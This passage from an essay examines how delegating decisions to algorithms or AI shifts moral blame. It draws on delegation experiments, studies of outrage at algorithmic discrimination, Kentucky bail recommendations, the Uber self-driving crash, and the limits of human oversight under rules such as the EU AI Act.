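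When A chose the unfair split himself, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from him. When he left the decision to B and B chose the same split, they took 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. The A players seem to have expected this, since 56% of them delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17% when they couldn't. Delegating also earned A players the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair split themselves.

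In another version, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. Receivers took 2.98 points from A when the die chose that split and 4.64 when he chose it himself. Delegating to the die therefore reduced his punishment by about a third, while delegating to a person had reduced it by more than two-thirds. Receivers may have found it harder to excuse A when there was nobody else to punish.

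An AI system might work like the die or like the human delegate. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) tested whether people prefer to delegate to a human or an AI. They asked 5,639 people in Germany and the United States to choose between a $5 donation for one child's mosquito net and a $7 donation for vitamin A for seven children. Both donations help prevent early deaths. Some participants could pass the choice to another participant, and others could pass it to an AI.

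Most people decided for themselves, but they were more likely to delegate to an AI than to a person. In the larger of two studies, 28% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 18% when it was a person. People who delegated felt less responsible, especially if they delegated to an AI. Participants who could use the AI also rated its moral abilities slightly higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (2.81 versus 2.63 out of 5). Hüholt and Szech think people convince themselves to trust the machine when they want to avoid making a choice.

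Nobody could punish these participants, so they were presumably protecting their own consciences. Those who delegated to the AI were still relying on other people's moral judgement, perhaps more than they realised, because Hüholt and Szech had trained it on the answers of participants who chose for themselves.

### Outrage at machines and their makers

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies based on the Amazon case. Participants read that either a recruiter or an algorithm had discriminated against women. They were less outraged by the algorithm and less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable, mainly because they didn't think a program could be prejudiced. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when their staff did.

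The effect may depend on the setting. In four later studies with 1,252 people, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, 2022) found that people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Findings on governments are also mixed. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) found that 1,098 Chinese citizens assigned less blame for official errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. But Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, 2025) found that 2,483 people in the Netherlands held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as by staff.

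The Dutch may be unusually alert to the problem. Their tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Even so, respondents assigned less responsibility to a public body when the algorithm came from an outside developer than when the body had built it itself. This gives agencies that want to avoid blame a reason to buy algorithms rather than build them.

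People also seem to judge a machine more strictly once they think about its makers. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave 1,002 American adults a story about a runaway train with four miners on board. All four will die unless somebody diverts the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Participants read one of four versions:

| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | They should divert it |
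| --- | --- | --- |
| A repairman | 71% | 73% |
| A repair robot | 71% | 79% |
| A repair robot programmed by the company's engineers | 62% | 68% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to divert the train | 63% | 65% |

Participants judged the robot and the repairman similarly. Mentioning that engineers had programmed the robot lowered approval by about ten percentage points, even though every robot has a programmer. Chen and Xie suggest that people expect more of engineers because engineers can plan ahead, while a repairman has to act on the spot.

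If that is right, it complicates Tetlock and colleagues' finding that people think better of a decision-maker who deliberates for a long time over a tragic trade-off. The engineers had plenty of time to think and still got less approval for sacrificing one life to save four. But Chen and Xie didn't vary how long anyone deliberated, and many people think diverting a train into someone is worse than failing to save them. Chen and Xie also asked what should be done, not whom to blame afterwards.

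An algorithm can therefore give an institution some of the protection from blame that a lottery does, but less reliably. People who see only the machine may excuse the institution behind it. Much of that protection could vanish if a journalist publishes the designers' emails, whereas a lottery's protection doesn't depend on secrecy.

### Officials with an algorithm to blame

Nobody seems to have counted how often officials publicly blame an algorithm, but a study of bail decisions suggests that being able to blame one affects what they decide. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examined Kentucky, where judges had long been able to see a score for the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not require money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but it did not change how the scores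 were calculated.

Judges became much more lenient towards these defendants than towards high-risk ones. Some had ignored the scores before 2011, but the new policy required judges to consider them. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk line. The recommendation gave judges almost no new information about a defendant, but if someone they released committed a crime, they could now share the blame with whoever designed the recommendations.

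The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. In the official abstract, Albright concludes more cautiously that recommendations may change the downsides of certain decisions. Judges may also have found it easier to follow a recommendation than to depart from it. If blame was the reason, shifting it may have done some good, because judges who fear bad press will tend to jail people who pose little danger.

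Institutions can also deflect blame for an algorithm by pointing to the staff who review its output. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit that families of dead patients filed against the American insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. The families allege that a program called nH Predict led the company to refuse to pay for care that doctors had approved, and that the company kept using it despite a 90% error rate because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the program was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case is unresolved, and its outcome may depend largely on what those reviewers did.

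### The nearest human

Rules that require human oversight are meant to ensure that somebody answers for a machine's decisions, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has warned that they can put the blame on the wrong person. A human operator who had little control over the technology or the company behind it may take the blame for a failure, and so protect both. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

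In 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The only person in the car was a safety driver, who had been streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, although the company kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off while its own system was driving. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She neglected her job, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but people are bad at watching a machine when they hardly ever have to intervene, as her job required.

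Experiments suggest that the public shares this tendency to blame the human. People blame a driverless car more than a human driver for a comparable crash, but Bonnefon and colleagues report that people blame the driver more when a car and its driver both fail to avoid a pedestrian. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, instead found that people blamed whichever of the two had broken a rule, and that blaming one reduced blame for the other. A company might therefore protect itself by appointing a human overseer whose failures would be visible.

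### When oversight is a real check

In 2022 the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight. They defer to software when it is wrong, and when they overrule it they often make the decision worse. Green argued that the policies therefore do harm by making faulty systems seem safe to adopt and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them.

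Evidence from bail decisions gives him some support. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose no better than at random. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes interviews with 23 judges and other legal officials in one American state, where judges routinely ignored a tool for predicting reoffending. They called it "useless" and "boring", and some court officials didn't know they were supposed to use it.

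Some arithmetic shows why it is hard to improve on a fairly good system. Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer catches 30 of these mistakes, but also wrongly reverses 5% of the 900 correct decisions, which is 45. The number of mistakes rises to

100 − 30 + 45 = 115.

If all mistakes matter equally, this reviewer helps only if they change fewer than 30 correct decisions, or about 3% of them, to wrong ones. Suppose the software improves and gets only 10 claims wrong. A reviewer who still catches 30% of the mistakes corrects three, so they help only if they spoil at most two of the 990 correct decisions. As the software improves, its reviewers have to be more careful, but they get less practice at finding mistakes.

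The EU's AI Act tries to prevent oversight from becoming a formality. Companies must design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. For some uses of facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

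These requirements address several of Green's complaints, but they don't specify what share of mistakes overseers must catch. An employer could train a recruiter, give her a button to overrule the software, and still expect her to review 400 applications a day, in which case her approval would reassure applicants without protecting them.

Oversight is more likely to work if the overseer knows something the software doesn't. A nurse who can see that a patient is turning blue has good reason to overrule a monitor that reports normal oxygen. A clerk who sees only the score and the data behind it usually has less to add. The overseer also needs enough time, and should risk no more by disagreeing with the software than by agreeing. Kentucky's judges were free to ignore the recommendation, but a judge who ignored it and turned out to be wrong would have had less of an excuse than one who followed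 it.

Tragic choices pose a further problem for overseers because there may be no correct answer to restore. If a doctor overrules a program that ranks two dying patients, she may just be replacing its values with her own. Skipping the kidney waiting list, for example, favoured patients who were already better off. It seems wiser to let overseers correct factual errors, such as a wrong blood type, and to settle the values in public before anyone uses the system. Green proposes a similar process for governments, in which an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public could then review the plan.

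An agency could gather that evidence by planting known mistakes among the cases its reviewers handle and publishing how many they catch. Airport security agencies already test screeners this way by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags.
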